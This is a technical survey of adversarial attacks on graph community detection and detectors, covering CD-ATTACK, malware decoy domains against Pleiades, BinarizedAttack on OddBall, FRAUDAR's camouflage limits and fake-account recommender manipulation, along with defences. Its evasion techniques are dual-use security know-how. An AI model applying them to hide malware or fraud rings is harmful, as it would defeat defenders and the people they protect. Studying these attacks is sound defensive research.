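To find communities without labels, a neural network needs a score that changes smoothly as its weights change. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack on Community Detection by Hiding Individuals*, built one from normalised cut. For a division into K groups, normalised cut is

(1/K) × sum over groups of (edges leaving the group / total degree of the group).

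A lower score is better. In the two-triangle graph, one edge leaves each triangle and each triangle has a total degree of 7, so dividing the graph into its two triangles scores 1/7, or 0.143. Moving node 3 into the other group raises the score to 0.35. Separating node 1 from the other nodes cuts only two edges but scores 0.58, because node 1 has no other edges. Putting the whole graph in one group would score 0, so the user has to fix K in advance.

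The detector is a graph convolutional network with two layers, so each node's vector depends on the attributes of nodes up to two steps away. Further layers turn the vector into K probabilities, one for each community. Let c_k be the list of all nodes' probabilities for community k, and C the table with these lists as columns. With A the adjacency matrix, D the diagonal matrix of degrees and N the number of nodes, training minimises

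−(1/K) Σ (c_kᵀ A c_k)/(c_kᵀ D c_k) + γ ‖(K/N) CᵀC − I‖².

If every node belongs fully to one community, the first term is the normalised cut minus 1. But giving every node the same probability for every community brings this term to −1, its lowest possible value, without dividing the graph. The second term penalises this even mixture with a value of K − 1, compared with 0 for a clear division into equal communities. With ten communities and γ = 0.1, as in the experiments, the even mixture has a loss of −0.1, while an equal division with a normalised cut of 0.2 has a loss of −0.8. The second term also favours communities of equal size, which real networks rarely have.

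### How CD-ATTACK chooses edges

CD-ATTACK, the attack that Li and colleagues built on this detector, assumes that the attacker has the whole graph but gets no response from the real system. It trains two networks in alternation. One is the detector above, which serves as the surrogate and trains on both the clean and the altered graph. The other is a generator that proposes altered graphs in three steps:

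1. A graph convolutional network gives each node a random vector, drawn from a distribution that the network learns, and attaches the node's attributes to it.
2. For each existing edge, the generator multiplies the vectors of the two end nodes entry by entry. A small network converts the result into a score for keeping the edge.
3. With m edges and a budget of B, the generator draws m − B edges to keep, favouring high scores, and deletes the rest.

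On small graphs, the generator uses half the budget for deletions and half for additions. On large graphs, it only deletes edges, because scoring every missing edge would take too long.

Sampling edges is not differentiable, so the attack trains the generator with reinforcement learning, which makes choices that led to a high reward more likely. The reward depends on the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), between the community probabilities of any two targets, so it rises only when the most similar pair moves apart.

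A similarity constraint penalises noticeable changes by summing the same divergence between each node's representations before and after the attack. One version uses the graph convolutional network to compare local neighbourhoods, while another uses personalised PageRank to compare each node's position in the whole graph. CD-ATTACK had the lowest penalty on both versions, as expected, since it was the only attack that optimised for them.

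In one example, the detector placed the researchers Sumit Chopra and Geoffrey Hinton in the same community. CD-ATTACK separated them by deleting an edge between two other people. DICE changes only edges that touch the group, so it would not have deleted this one.

### Ten changes on co-author and transaction graphs

Li and colleagues tested the attack on four graphs. Two are co-author graphs from DBLP, with 305 research keywords as attributes. The other two show transactions between anonymised users of the Chinese technology company Tencent, with seven attributes per user. DBLP-medium has 5,304 authors and 28,464 edges, so the budget of ten changes is 0.035% of its edges. Finance-medium has 5,206 users and only 5,494 edges, so a single edge is often the only link between a whole branch and the rest of the graph. The larger versions have about 20,000 nodes each.

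The researchers used Infomap to divide each graph into ten communities, then chose the five best-connected nodes and five random nodes from each community as targets. The table gives the two parts of Waniek and colleagues' concealment score as percentages. Spread measures how widely the targets are scattered, and cover is the proportion of non-target nodes in the same community as a target. The modularity attack comes from Fionda and Pirrò, and the random attack flips edges between targets and random nodes.

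| Graph (spread / cover) | DICE | Modularity | Random | CD-ATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP-medium | 6.35 / 41.44 | 7.33 / 44.88 | 6.55 / 42.22 | 13.72 / 52.00 |
| Finance-medium | 3.25 / 53.55 | 2.80 / 52.00 | 2.53 / 42.66 | 3.32 / 63.00 |
| DBLP-large | 6.91 / 50.77 | 7.04 / 53.67 | 6.25 / 44.66 | 8.11 / 57.62 |
| Finance-large | 3.66 / 72.11 | 3.08 / 72.11 | 1.74 / 55.11 | 4.14 / 87.33 |

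CD-ATTACK did best throughout, but its lead in spread was large only on DBLP-medium. On Finance-medium it beat DICE by 0.07 points.

These scores were measured after the attack. Li and colleagues give none for the clean graphs, reasoning that all the attacks start from the same graph. The attacks can therefore be compared with each other, but the size of each effect is unknown. If the clean spread on DBLP-medium was 7%, the modularity attack had almost no effect, whereas if it was 0, CD-ATTACK had about twice the effect of the modularity attack. Some of the weaker attacks may have made the targets easier to find.

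The 13.72% spread must be an average over groups smaller than the full 100 targets, probably the ten targets from each Infomap community. If all 100 formed one group, at least ten of them would share a community, and spread could not exceed 10%. For a group of ten, a spread of 13.9% could mean that its members are in six communities with at most four in any one, and 6.7% could mean four communities with at most five in any one.

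Li and colleagues also varied the budget on DBLP-medium from 2 to 20 changes. Both scores rose quickly up to ten changes and then levelled off.

### Transfer to node2vec and ComE

To test whether the attack transfers, Li and colleagues ran two other detectors on the altered graphs. One fits node2vec and then groups the node vectors with k-means. The other, ComE, learns node vectors and communities together.

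| Detector and graph (spread / cover) | DICE | Modularity | Random | CD-ATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| node2vec, DBLP-medium | 3.05 / 21.11 | 2.12 / 8.77 | 2.54 / 8.33 | 4.04 / 21.77 |
| node2vec, Finance-medium | 12.78 / 23.70 | 14.44 / 18.15 | 12.78 / 18.15 | 13.89 / 33.34 |
| ComE, DBLP-medium | 3.08 / 5.33 | 1.58 / 5.18 | 3.14 / 4.77 | 5.56 / 7.33 |
| ComE, Finance-medium | 5.56 / 45.00 | 10.00 / 41.67 | 4.44 / 28.33 | 5.56 / 65.00 |

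The modularity attack scattered the Finance-medium targets more widely than CD-ATTACK did under both detectors, and by a large margin with ComE. CD-ATTACK had the best cover in every row. Without scores on the unmodified graphs, even its wins are weak evidence of transfer. With node2vec on Finance-medium, random flips produced a spread of 12.78%, so the targets may have been almost as scattered in the unmodified graph. node2vec also ignores attributes, so we can infer little from its results about neural detectors that use them.

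### When the defender responds

In *Attacking and Securing Community Detection*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported scores on clean graphs and let the attacker and defender react to each other. Their attack is also called CD-ATTACK but has no generator. It assigns a weight to every possible flip near a target, makes the flips with the highest weights, and adjusts the weights using gradients from the surrogate. On a graph of 89,250 Flickr images, the attack took 1.43 hours, compared with 83.61 hours for a version based on reinforcement learning.

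The defender changes edges too, aiming to make linked nodes more alike. It lowers

Σ (x_i − x_j)² / Σ x_i²,

where x is an attribute, the upper sum runs over the edges and the lower one over the nodes. Suppose that x is 1 for nodes 1, 2 and 3 of the two-triangle graph and 0 for the others. Only the edge between the triangles contributes, and the value is 1/3. If the attacker adds an edge from node 1 to node 6, the value doubles. Deleting either of the two connecting edges brings it back to 1/3, so the defender cannot tell the false edge from the real one. Adding an edge never lowers the value, so the formula by itself gives no reason to restore a link that the attacker deleted.

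In the combined framework, CD-GAME, the attacker moves first and takes the defender's likely response into account. Niu and colleagues prove that this game has an equilibrium, which follows from the finite number of possible moves. The proof does not guarantee that their gradient steps reach it. The table shows the results on a DBLP graph with the same numbers of authors and edges as DBLP-medium.

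| DBLP (spread / cover) | Neural surrogate | Louvain | Leiden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean graph | 3.61 / 34.11 | 4.02 / 37.45 | 4.21 / 37.18 |
| Attack, no defence | 6.06 / 44.89 | 5.86 / 45.19 | 5.63 / 45.42 |
| Same attack, then defence | 3.58 / 35.67 | 3.88 / 36.71 | 3.65 / 36.94 |
| Attack that anticipates the defence | 4.54 / 41.02 | 4.83 / 42.34 | 4.59 / 42.61 |

The defence almost cancelled the attack when the attacker did not plan for it. An attacker who did plan for it kept 38% of the gain in spread on the surrogate and 64% of the gain in cover. In an example centred on the researcher Yoshua Bengio, the attacker who did not plan for the defence deleted one edge, and the defender put it back. The attacker who planned for it flipped two edges between less similar nodes, and the defender added an edge that undid neither flip. Used as a defence, the randomised smoothing of Jia and colleagues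 lowered spread only from 6.06% to 5.73%.

If the clean spread of 3.61% also held for the 2020 surrogate, the original CD-ATTACK added about 10 percentage points and the modularity attack about 4. But Niu and colleagues' reinforcement learning version of the original CD-ATTACK reached a spread of only 5.02% on this graph. They trained a new surrogate and allowed changes only close to the targets, which may explain the difference. Allowing changes up to three steps away raised the new attack's spread from 6.06% to 8.36%.

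The results on two of their other graphs are less reliable. On a graph of Amazon photography products, the scores for DICE, the modularity attack and CD-ATTACK exactly match those reported for DBLP-large in 2020. Several scores on Cora also match those for Finance-medium. The graphs are unrelated, so the matches probably come from a copying error.

### Changing attributes as well as links

CD-ATTACK does not change node attributes. To measure how much attributes matter, Manatova, Moriano and Camp (2026), in *Community Concealment from Graph Neural Networks*, generated graphs of 1,000 nodes with known communities. They varied the share of links between communities from 1% to 50%, and the distance between the communities' average attributes from almost zero to five times the variation within a community. The main detector was DMoN, a graph convolutional network trained to maximise modularity.

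DICE hid communities best when many links already crossed between them and their attributes overlapped. Deleting links worked better than adding them. Manatova and colleagues then predicted concealment from nine properties each community had before the attack. The ratio of outside to inside links and the distance in attributes together accounted for 86% of the predictive importance for spread and 79% for cover. This ranking partly reflects the design, because the experiment deliberately varied these two properties over a wide range.

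The proposed method, FCom-DICE, deletes links inside the group at random, as DICE does. For each link it adds, it picks a random member and finds the outside community with the most similar average attributes. It then links the member to someone in that community and replaces the member's attributes with the community's average. When only 1% of links crossed between communities, FCom-DICE raised spread by more than 2,000% over DICE at moderate attribute distances, though DICE's spread was close to 0 in these cases, which inflates the percentage. When attributes overlapped almost completely, the advantage shrank to as little as 8% for spread and 2% for cover.

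The budget counts links but not rewritten attributes, which favours FCom-DICE. For example, a community of 40 nodes with 25 links each, 90% of them internal, has 450 internal links, so a budget of 20% allows 90 flips. If half of these are additions, about 27 of the 40 members end up with another community's average attributes, whereas DICE changes no attributes. The comparison also does not separate the benefit of better-chosen links from that of the new attributes.

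Rewriting attributes can expose the group. With the most distinct attributes, a statistical test detected the change in about half the graphs when only 21 to 30 of the 1,000 nodes had new attributes. Node degrees were harder to distinguish from the originals and met a standard criterion for unnoticeable changes at budgets of up to 15% of the group's internal links.

Manatova and colleagues also tested networks from Wikipedia, Facebook and Bitcoin, using repeated Louvain runs to define the communities. With DMoN, FCom-DICE's advantage was largest on Wikipedia and generally smallest on Facebook. Two other neural detectors, DiffPool and MinCut, often put nearly everyone in one community, so the group was already well hidden before the attack. MinCut is trained to minimise a form of normalised cut, so its results suggest that the penalty against useless answers does not always work.

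### Neural detectors under edge removal

A detector's own weakness can thus look like a successful attack. In *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks*, Goel, Moriano and colleagues (2025) reported how well six detectors recovered known communities as the damage increased. DMoN, DiffPool and MinCut work without labels, while the other three learn from labelled nodes. The score, element-centric similarity, is 1 when the detected communities match the known ones exactly.

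The experiments removed the links of 10% to 70% of the nodes, chosen either at random or with a preference for nodes that lie on many shortest paths. These changes are much larger than CD-ATTACK's, which altered 0.035% of the edges in DBLP-medium. Removing every link of a random 70% of the nodes leaves only about 9% of the edges. On generated graphs with strong communities, DMoN's score fell from 0.82 to 0.44 under random removal and from 0.80 to 0.43 under targeted removal. MinCut's score fell from 0.54 to 0.21 under random removal and from 0.52 to 0.20 under targeted removal. Targeting made little difference, probably because so few edges survived either way.

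Goel and colleagues conclude that detectors trained without labels, and DMoN in particular, resist severe damage better. The results on three citation networks support this only for DMoN. Targeted removal lowered its score by an average of 50%, compared with 70% for MinCut and 73% for DiffPool. The detectors trained with labels lost between 56% and 74%.

The experiments also included Metattack and a similar attack called Nettack. On generated graphs with strong communities, Nettack lowered the score of a label-trained graph convolutional network by 0.27, to 0.53, and DMoN's score by 0.18, to 0.64. Both attacks were designed for models that learn from labels, which DMoN does not, and this may explain part of DMoN's advantage.

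### Are they more fragile than Louvain?

Goel and colleagues did not test Louvain or Leiden, and the best neural detector they tested, DMoN, itself maximises modularity. The most direct comparison of a neural detector with Louvain and Leiden is Niu and colleagues' test on DBLP, where the attack raised spread by 2.45 points on the neural surrogate, 1.84 on Louvain and 1.42 on Leiden. The surrogate looks slightly more fragile, but the attacker computed the flips against it, and an attack designed for Louvain could reverse the order.

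Comparing results across separate studies is also risky. Leeney and McConville, in *Uncertainty in GNN Learning Evaluations*, attribute confusing benchmarks of neural detectors to the many choices that go into an evaluation. Even the choice of score can change the ranking of older methods. In *Robustness of community structure under edge addition* (2023), Infomap appeared less robust than Louvain and Leiden by normalised mutual information. By element-centric similarity, it appeared the most robust of four algorithms, even though it was returning a single community by the end of that test.

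Some simple methods without neural networks tolerate a great deal of damage. *Robustness of shallow graph embedding methods for community detection* (2024) reports that, with strong communities and vectors of length 16, an embedding made from eigenvectors kept a similarity score near 1 until 60% of the nodes had been randomly removed. With vectors of length 32, the score stayed near 1 only until 25% had been removed. DMoN's fall to 0.44 is not directly comparable, because DMoN still had to place the nodes that had lost their links, whereas here the removed nodes left the graph entirely.

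The evidence therefore does not establish that neural detectors are more fragile than modularity methods when only edges change. However, neural detectors that use node attributes can also be attacked through them. In the generated graphs of Goel and colleagues, shifting the attributes lowered DMoN's score by an average of 6.2% per step, compared with about 3.5% per step for removing edges, although the steps are not equivalent. Louvain ignores attributes, so a false profile does not affect it unless the profile also attracts new links.

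## Tests on malware and fraud detection

Security teams often cluster graphs that their opponents help create. An infected computer adds an edge whenever it looks up a new domain name, and a fraudster adds one with every fake review or transfer. In 2017 Chen and colleagues ran an unusually realistic test of what such opponents can do. They attacked a copy of a commercial malware detector running on traffic from a telecommunications company, and two of their three simulated attackers could not see that traffic.

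### Clustering failed lookups

Malware usually needs instructions from its operator. If it always contacted the same domain name, defenders could block that name, so some malware computes a long list of new names every day and tries them until one works. The operator registers only a few of these names. Lookups of the others fail, and computers with the same infection have failed lookups for the same names.

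The detector, Pleiades, uses this pattern. It builds a graph that links each computer (host) to the failed names it looked up. It then clusters names that the same hosts requested, without using labels. A classifier uses the spelling of the names in each cluster, such as their length and letter frequencies, to predict which malware family produced them.

Chen and colleagues ran their version of Pleiades on twelve days of traffic from December 2016. On an average day, 262,000 hosts looked up 1.8 million different failed names. The system found twelve new malware families, so the copy evidently worked. The original Pleiades uses spectral clustering, which factorises the table of hosts and names and groups the resulting vectors. Chen and colleagues also tried Louvain and node2vec for this step.

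The three attackers could see different amounts of this graph, from only their own part to all of it. The middle attacker used a day of traffic from a US university as a stand-in. That traffic included 8,782 hosts and 210,000 failed names, and only 227 of those names appeared in the company's data.

### Decoys with the same neighbours

The targeted noise injection attack adds decoy domain names to the graph. Each decoy has the same edges as a real malware name, meaning that the same hosts look up both. Matrix factorisation gives two names with identical edges identical vectors, and Louvain calculates the same gain for moving either of them into a given community. The clustering step therefore tends to put them together, whatever the rest of the graph looks like. The classifier then receives a cluster in which half the names are decoys, or two thirds if the attacker adds two per real name.

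The table shows the percentage of malware clusters that the classifier labelled correctly when the least informed attacker added one decoy per real name. The last column gives the result after a defence described below.

| Clustering method | Before the attack | After the attack | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral | 99.6 | 0 | used for retraining |
| Louvain | 80 | 2 | 98 |
| node2vec | 89 | 0.8 | 98 |

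Knowing more did not help the attacker. With spectral clustering, the classifier mislabelled every cluster at all three levels of knowledge. An attacker without the full graph cannot calculate where its names will end up, but it does not need to if it copies its own edges.

The infected hosts did look up both kinds of name, so the clustering step did not really fail. The classifier failed because Chen and colleagues had trained it on clusters without decoys. A measure such as modularity might have shown no damage. The results are therefore stronger evidence about systems that pass clusters to a fixed second stage than about weaknesses in Louvain or node2vec.

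The decoys require extra lookups, which could make infected hosts easier to notice. About 91% of these hosts were already among the 5% with the most failed names, and the attack raised their average percentile by only 0.11. The other 9% rose from an average percentile of 70 to 89, or to 94 with two decoys per name. A defender who investigated every host above the 95th percentile would have about 13,000 to check each day, most of them probably harmless.

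### Breaking up the malware cluster

The other attack removes names and edges from the malware's part of the graph until the group is too small or sparse for the embedding to represent. An embedding with few dimensions keeps the largest patterns and loses small ones. Names from many small groups then end up in one huge mixed cluster, where they are useless to the classifier.

Chen and colleagues tested this on one group of 10 infected hosts and 618 domain names. They tried many combinations of the number of names kept and the number of hosts looking up each one. About 75% of the combinations hid the group from spectral clustering with 35 dimensions, and 71% hid it from node2vec. These percentages count every combination equally, including those that would leave the malware barely able to reach its operator, so the number of edges the attacker has to give up is more informative. The original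 group had 48% of the possible edges between its hosts and names.

| Clustering method | Highest density that hid the group | Loss of edges |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral, 35 dimensions | 0.61 | none |
| Spectral, 50 | 0.45 | 6% |
| Spectral, 80 | 0.26 | 46% |
| Spectral, 100 | 0.19 | 60% |
| Spectral, 200 | 0.10 | 79% |
| Spectral, 300 | 0.26 | 46% |
| node2vec | 0.065 | 86% |

With 35 dimensions, the group could evade detection with more edges than before. For node2vec, the table shows the density at which evasion was certain. Denser groups sometimes evaded detection too, depending on which random walks the algorithm sampled.

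An attacker with only the university's traffic could test the attack on it first. Every combination that hid the group in the university graph also hid it in the company's graph. This is better evidence of transfer than most benchmark experiments, because the attacker never saw the target graph and the two graphs had almost no failed names in common. The attack transferred because the university network was smaller. When Chen and colleagues kept only 10% of the company's hosts, most combinations failed, and more of them succeeded as the network grew. A test on a small benchmark graph may therefore underestimate how easily a group of fixed size can hide from an embedding of fixed length.

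Chen and colleagues argue that Louvain resists this attack because it does not compress the graph. A tiny group with no outside links remains its own community, so the attacker would have to break the group into pieces too small to classify. Each infected host would then need its own list of names, which would make the malware very hard to run. They considered the attack impractical for this reason and did not test it.

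The argument holds for isolated groups, but infected computers also look up other names that fail, such as typing errors. These names link the groups to the rest of the graph, and because of the resolution limit, a single link can merge two small groups. Even without an attack, 7 of the 71 communities that contained malware names were only 40% to 70% malware. Louvain also had the lowest accuracy on clean data, so Chen and colleagues expect defenders to prefer the two embedding methods.

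### Retraining and safer settings

Chen and colleagues defended against decoys by retraining the classifier on clusters that contained them, taken from spectral clustering. The retrained classifier correctly labelled 98% of the attacked clusters with either Louvain or node2vec as the clustering method. When the attacker doubled the number of decoys, classifiers retrained on the smaller number mislabelled 7.3% of clusters on average, compared with 100% before retraining.

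With Louvain, the retrained classifier did better on attacked clusters than the original did on clean ones. It may have learned to recognise the decoys themselves, since those used in training and testing came from the same source. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the defence covers only noise the defender has already seen. Retraining also produced more false alarms. For the Pykspa malware family, for example, the false positive rate rose from 0.32% to about 1.6%.

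The defender can prepare for the second attack by running it in advance and choosing the settings that make it least successful. For spectral clustering, the common rule of stopping where extra dimensions add little detail had led to a choice of 35 dimensions. Raising this to 200 reduced the share of successful combinations from 75% to about 25%. For node2vec, shortening the walks from 20 steps to 12 reduced it from 62% to 51%. Adding too many dimensions can help the attacker, however, as hiding took less effort at 300 than at 200. All these settings were chosen using one malware group, and the best settings might differ for a group of another size.

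### Evasion attempts in live traffic

The company's traffic contained real attempts to confuse defenders. The Pykspa malware family looked up two sets of domain names that looked identical to a human analyst, though only one set mattered, along with a list of harmless names. Qakbot, another family, generated extra names when it detected that someone was analysing it. Chen and colleagues describe these attempts as unsuccessful and still primitive.

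Pykspa's behaviour resembles targeted noise injection, but the classifier recognised almost all its clusters. The training data included Pykspa clusters from live traffic, so the classifier probably learned the decoys along with the real names. This supports retraining as a defence against decoys that stay the same.

Other malware evaded the classifier for a while. Some of the newly discovered families used a name format missing from the training data, and the classifier labeled them with low confidence. After retraining on the families found during the twelve days, it identified later variants of one of these families with high confidence. None of this malware appears to have targeted the clustering step, so the traffic does not show that criminals use either attack that Chen and colleagues designed.

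### BinarizedAttack on OddBall

Fraud detectors often score individual accounts instead of returning whole groups. OddBall, a widely used method that needs no labels, looks at each account's immediate neighbourhood. It counts the account's neighbours, N, and the edges in the neighbourhood, E, which include those between the account and its neighbours and those among the neighbours. In most networks E grows roughly as a power of N, so OddBall fits a straight line to the logarithms of the two counts. If F is the number of edges that the line predicts, the account's score is

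(larger of E and F / smaller of E and F) × log(|E − F| + 1).

Suppose an account has ten neighbours and the line predicts 20 edges. If no two neighbours are linked, E is 10 and the score is 4.8. If all of them are linked to one another, E is 55 and the score is 9.9. Both patterns are suspicious. The first could be an account that contacts strangers at random, and the second a ring of accounts that all link to one another. In the first case, adding five edges among the neighbours would halve the score to 2.4, and adding ten would reduce it to zero, provided the line did not move.

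The line moves when the graph is altered, because OddBall refits it. Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *BinarizedAttack*, designed an attack that accounts for this. Least squares gives a formula for the line, which they substitute into the attacker's objective so that they don't have to refit the line for each candidate change. The attack gives every pair of nodes a value between 0 and 1, and flips the pair, adding or removing its edge, if the value reaches one half. At each step it measures the effect of these flips and uses the gradient to adjust the values. When Zhu and colleagues instead rounded only at the end, as Sun and colleagues did for embeddings, the attack failed in several cases.

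They tested the attack on two artificial graphs and on samples of about 1,000 nodes from a blogging network, Wikipedia votes and a Bitcoin trading platform. The targets were 10 or 30 of the 50 nodes with the highest scores. The attack lowered the targets' total score by up to 90% while changing fewer than 5% of the edges. This took about four edge flips per target on the Bitcoin network, five on the blogging network and nine on the Wikipedia network.

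These figures measure how far the scores fell, not how many targets escaped a detection threshold. The targets were also unusual nodes, not known fraudsters. More importantly, Zhu and colleagues assume that the attacker can tamper with the defender's data collection and so change any edge in the graph. Without that access, a fraudster whose neighbours don't know one another would have to persuade them to link up.

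Zhu and colleagues also tested transfer to two detectors that learn from labels: GAL, a graph neural network, and ReFeX, which starts from counts like OddBall's and combines them over wider neighbourhoods. With 2% of edges changed, GAL's estimated probability that the targets were anomalous fell by about 25%, so a target that had scored 0.9 would still score 0.68. On the Wikipedia network, 100 edge flips lowered ReFeX's estimate by 56%. The training labels came from OddBall's scores, so both detectors had learned to imitate OddBall, which makes transfer easier. A follow-up, *From Bi-Level to One-Level* (2022), reports that edge flips computed against a surrogate graph neural network also worked on six other detectors of that type.

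Fitting the line by methods that give less weight to outliers helped only slightly. Such methods keep a few bad points from pulling the line towards them, but the attack can succeed by moving the targets' points to the line. A defender with an older copy of the graph might do better by comparing it with the current one. Zhu and colleagues ran a statistical test on the number of edges in each neighbourhood before and after the attack, and reported a significant change in one of 15 trials at a strict 1% threshold. At the usual 5%, the test would have detected the attack in ten trials, including all those on the Bitcoin and Wikipedia networks.

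### How much camouflage can help

Fraudsters who sell fake reviews or followers have to create many edges to the same customers. They can try to look normal by also reviewing popular products or following celebrities, which researchers call camouflage. *FRAUDAR* (Hooi, Song and colleagues, 2016) presents a detector and proves that this kind of camouflage does not lower a group's suspicion score.

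FRAUDAR looks for a dense group of accounts and products. An edge to a product with d reviews has weight 1/log(d + 5), so reviews of popular products count for less. A group's density is the total weight of its edges divided by its number of accounts and products. The defender can also add weight to accounts that look suspicious for other reasons. The algorithm starts with the whole graph, repeatedly removes the account or product that contributes the least weight, and returns the densest group it encountered. Hooi and colleagues prove that this group is at least half as dense as the densest group in the graph.

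The camouflage result holds because the weight of each review depends on how many reviews the product has. Reviews of honest products add edges outside the fraudulent group, but they don't remove edges inside it or change the number of reviews of the products that paid for fraud. The group's density therefore stays the same. If weights depended instead on how many reviews each account had written, a fraudster could dilute them by writing more.

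Hooi and colleagues also limit how many fake reviews can go undetected. Suppose a ring has a accounts and p paying products, and at least a share s of each paying product's reviews come from the ring. A product then has at most a/s reviews, so each fake review has a weight of at least 1/log(a/s + 5). No group can be more than twice as dense as the returned group, whose density is g. The number of fake reviews is therefore at most

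2(a + p) × g × log(a/s + 5).

With g = 0.25 and s = 0.5, a ring of 50 accounts serving 100 products can post at most 349 fake reviews without being caught, or about seven per account. With 500 accounts the limit is 2,074, or about four per account. A ring that wants to sell more reviews therefore needs many more accounts.

On a TripAdvisor graph, Hooi and colleagues put the limit on fake reviews from 50 accounts below 2% of the possible edges, or less than one per product. Their formula gives a looser limit. The average product in the graph has about 45 reviewers, and a product with that many reviewers forms a group with them that has a density of 0.25. Twice the density of the group the algorithm returns must be at least 0.25, so the formula's limit for 50 accounts and 100 products is at least 174 fake reviews, or 3.5% of the possible edges. The proof compares only densities, so it does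 not show that the returned group contains every account in the ring.

In tests with artificial fraud on an Amazon graph, FRAUDAR found the fake accounts with an F1 above 0.95 once the fraud ring had at least 4% of its possible edges, with or without camouflage. On a 2009 Twitter graph with 1.47 billion follows, it flagged a group of 4,031 followers and 4,313 accounts they followed, with 68% of the possible edges between them. Hooi and colleagues checked a sample by hand, without knowing which accounts FRAUDAR had flagged. They judged 57% of the flagged followers to be fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 25% of unflagged accounts with similar numbers of followers. The rest of the group may include innocent users.

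Fraudsters can avoid the limit by spreading their edges over more accounts. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) cites a campaign on Weibo, a Chinese social network, that used 3 million fake accounts to follow only 20 customers. These accounts had about three in every million possible links, close to the level among legitimate users. That figure counts links between fake accounts, which the campaign had no reason to create, and it still implies about five to ten follows per account, compared with about 1,400 edges per account in the Twitter group. With 3 million accounts and g = 0.25, FRAUDAR's formula allows 23 million fake follows, and g would be much higher in a network containing a group like the one on Twitter. FRAUDAR therefore protects well against camouflage but poorly against a ring with an almost unlimited supply of accounts.

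### Graph methods in fraud departments

*Dupin* (Jiang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes how Grab, a delivery and payments company in Southeast Asia, uses these methods to look for customers and merchants who collude to abuse coupons. Colluders form small groups that trade with each other repeatedly, whereas popular merchants attract large, sparse groups of customers. Grab uses FRAUDAR's density measure by default, and its transaction graph has 2 billion edges.

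At this scale, delay matters as much as accuracy. One comparison covered three systems that all used FRAUDAR's density measure. The system with an average delay of 3.6 seconds blocked 94.5% of suspicious transactions, the one with a delay of 198 seconds blocked 45.3%, and the one with a delay of 100 minutes blocked 3%. A fraudster who is certain to be caught within two hours may therefore still make a profit. These percentages cover only transactions that a system could identify as suspicious, so they do not measure how much fraud the density measure misses.

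A faster update method can also weaken the guarantee. The system with the 198-second delay kept the weights of old edges fixed when new edges arrived. Its density estimates were off by 24.4% within a day and by 30.3% within a week, and its precision fell from 87.9% to 68.3%. Hooi and colleagues' limit assumes correct weights, so it does not strictly apply to such a system.

*Fraud Detection Through Large-Scale Graph Clustering with Heterogeneous Link Transformation* (Liu, 2025) describes a system in use at a large payment platform. The system distinguishes hard links, where two accounts share a phone number, bank card or other identity record, from soft links, such as a shared device or internet address. It first merges all accounts connected by hard links, which reduces 25 million nodes to 7.7 million. It then fits LINE to the soft links and clusters the vectors. This covered twice as many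 accounts as using hard links alone.

Liu says many fraud rings deliberately avoid sharing verified identifiers, so hard links alone miss many of them. These rings remove edges from the graph by using a separate phone number or card for each account. Soft links can still connect the accounts, but they also connect strangers who use the same public Wi-Fi. Merging hard-linked accounts protects against some edge changes, since soft links inside a merged group no longer affect the result. But it makes false hard links more dangerous, because one such link would merge two whole groups.

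Other systems use the community detection algorithms that researchers have attacked on benchmarks. *Maintaining Leiden Communities in Large Dynamic Graphs* (Lin, Hu et al., 2026) reports that ByteDance uses Leiden to detect anomalies in a graph with 100 million nodes and 2 billion edges. *Intelligent Anti-Money Laundering Solution Based upon Novel Community Detection* (2025) applies a variant of Louvain to about 10 million real bank transfers from one week in 2016 and gives each community a risk score. Splitting a laundering ring across several communities could lower the score of each part, even if every suspicious transfer remained in the data.

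### What an edge costs

Malware can make extra lookups with almost no effort, and the operator controls every infected host. Pleiades is therefore an unusually easy target, and its collapse under decoys is a poor guide to how easily a payment fraudster could defeat a fraud detector. Chen and colleagues warn that attackers face different constraints in other graphs, where some edges are hard to add and others are essential to the attack.

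Deleting edges can defeat the purpose of a fraud, because some edges record activity the fraud depends on. A money launderer has to move money, a seller of followers has to deliver them, and a coupon abuser has to make purchases. They can spread this activity over more accounts, but each account needs a phone number, a card or at least a convincing history. Adding edges to honest users is easier on a social network than on a payment platform, where each edge may require a real transaction.

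Attackers are also limited in which edges they can change. Niu and colleagues kept changes close to the targets because real attackers rarely control more, but even this may assume too much control if the nearby accounts belong to honest people. FRAUDAR's assumptions are closer to conditions on a review site, where fraudsters can add any edge from their own accounts but can't obtain honest reviews for their customers at will.

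Information outside the graph can expose a fraud ring that has hidden its edges. An investigator can check identity documents, payment histories or the text of reviews, and FRAUDAR can include such evidence as extra weight on an account. Adding signals does not always make a system safer, because attackers can corrupt those too. Pleiades also used the spelling of domain names, and the decoys succeeded by corrupting that signal.

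Operators also refit their graphs, as Pleiades does by clustering each day's traffic afresh, so an attack has to work every day. If a group has a 70% chance of escaping node2vec each day, and the days are independent, its chance of escaping for a whole week is 8%. Chen and colleagues suggest that defenders use this randomness to catch groups that evade detection only by luck. This helps only if defenders keep a record of earlier detections, because a defender who looks only at today's clusters would miss the group on most days.

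Large graphs may change too quickly for a complete refit. At ByteDance, running Leiden from scratch delays anomaly detection by several hours, so Lin and colleagues developed a method, now in use there, that updates only the parts of the community division that new edges affect. An update starts from the previous division, unlike the fresh runs that Q-Attack relies on, so it may keep an old community even when a different division has become slightly better. It could also keep communities wrongly merged after the edges that caused the merger are gone.

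## Tests on recommendation systems

Fake accounts can change what a shop recommends as well as what its fraud detectors find. Many recommenders use a graph of users and items, where an edge means that a user clicked, bought or rated an item. They recommend the items closest to a user, measuring closeness by random walks or by the similarity of node vectors. Anyone with an account can add edges to this graph, and sellers have an incentive to do so to get their own items recommended.

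### How a fake account pulls two products together

Suppose ten customers have clicked a popular phone. Three of them have also clicked a phone case, and the other seven, including Ann, have clicked only the phone. A walk from Ann goes to the phone, then to a random one of its ten customers, then to a random one of that customer's items. It ends at the case with probability 3/10 × 1/2, or 15%.

A seller now creates a fake account that clicks the phone and the seller's own charger, which had no clicks before. The phone has 11 customers, so the walk ends at the charger with probability 1/11 × 1/2, or 4.5%. With four such accounts, the charger's probability rises to 14.3% and the case's falls to 10.7%. A recommender that ranks items by this probability would then show Ann the charger first.

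Four accounts are enough because only three customers linked the phone to the case. If the phone had 1,000 customers and 300 of them had clicked the case, the seller would need 301 accounts. A popular product therefore offers a larger audience but usually requires more accounts. Camouflage also weakens the attack, since an account that clicks eight unrelated items as well sends only a tenth of its walks to the charger instead of half.

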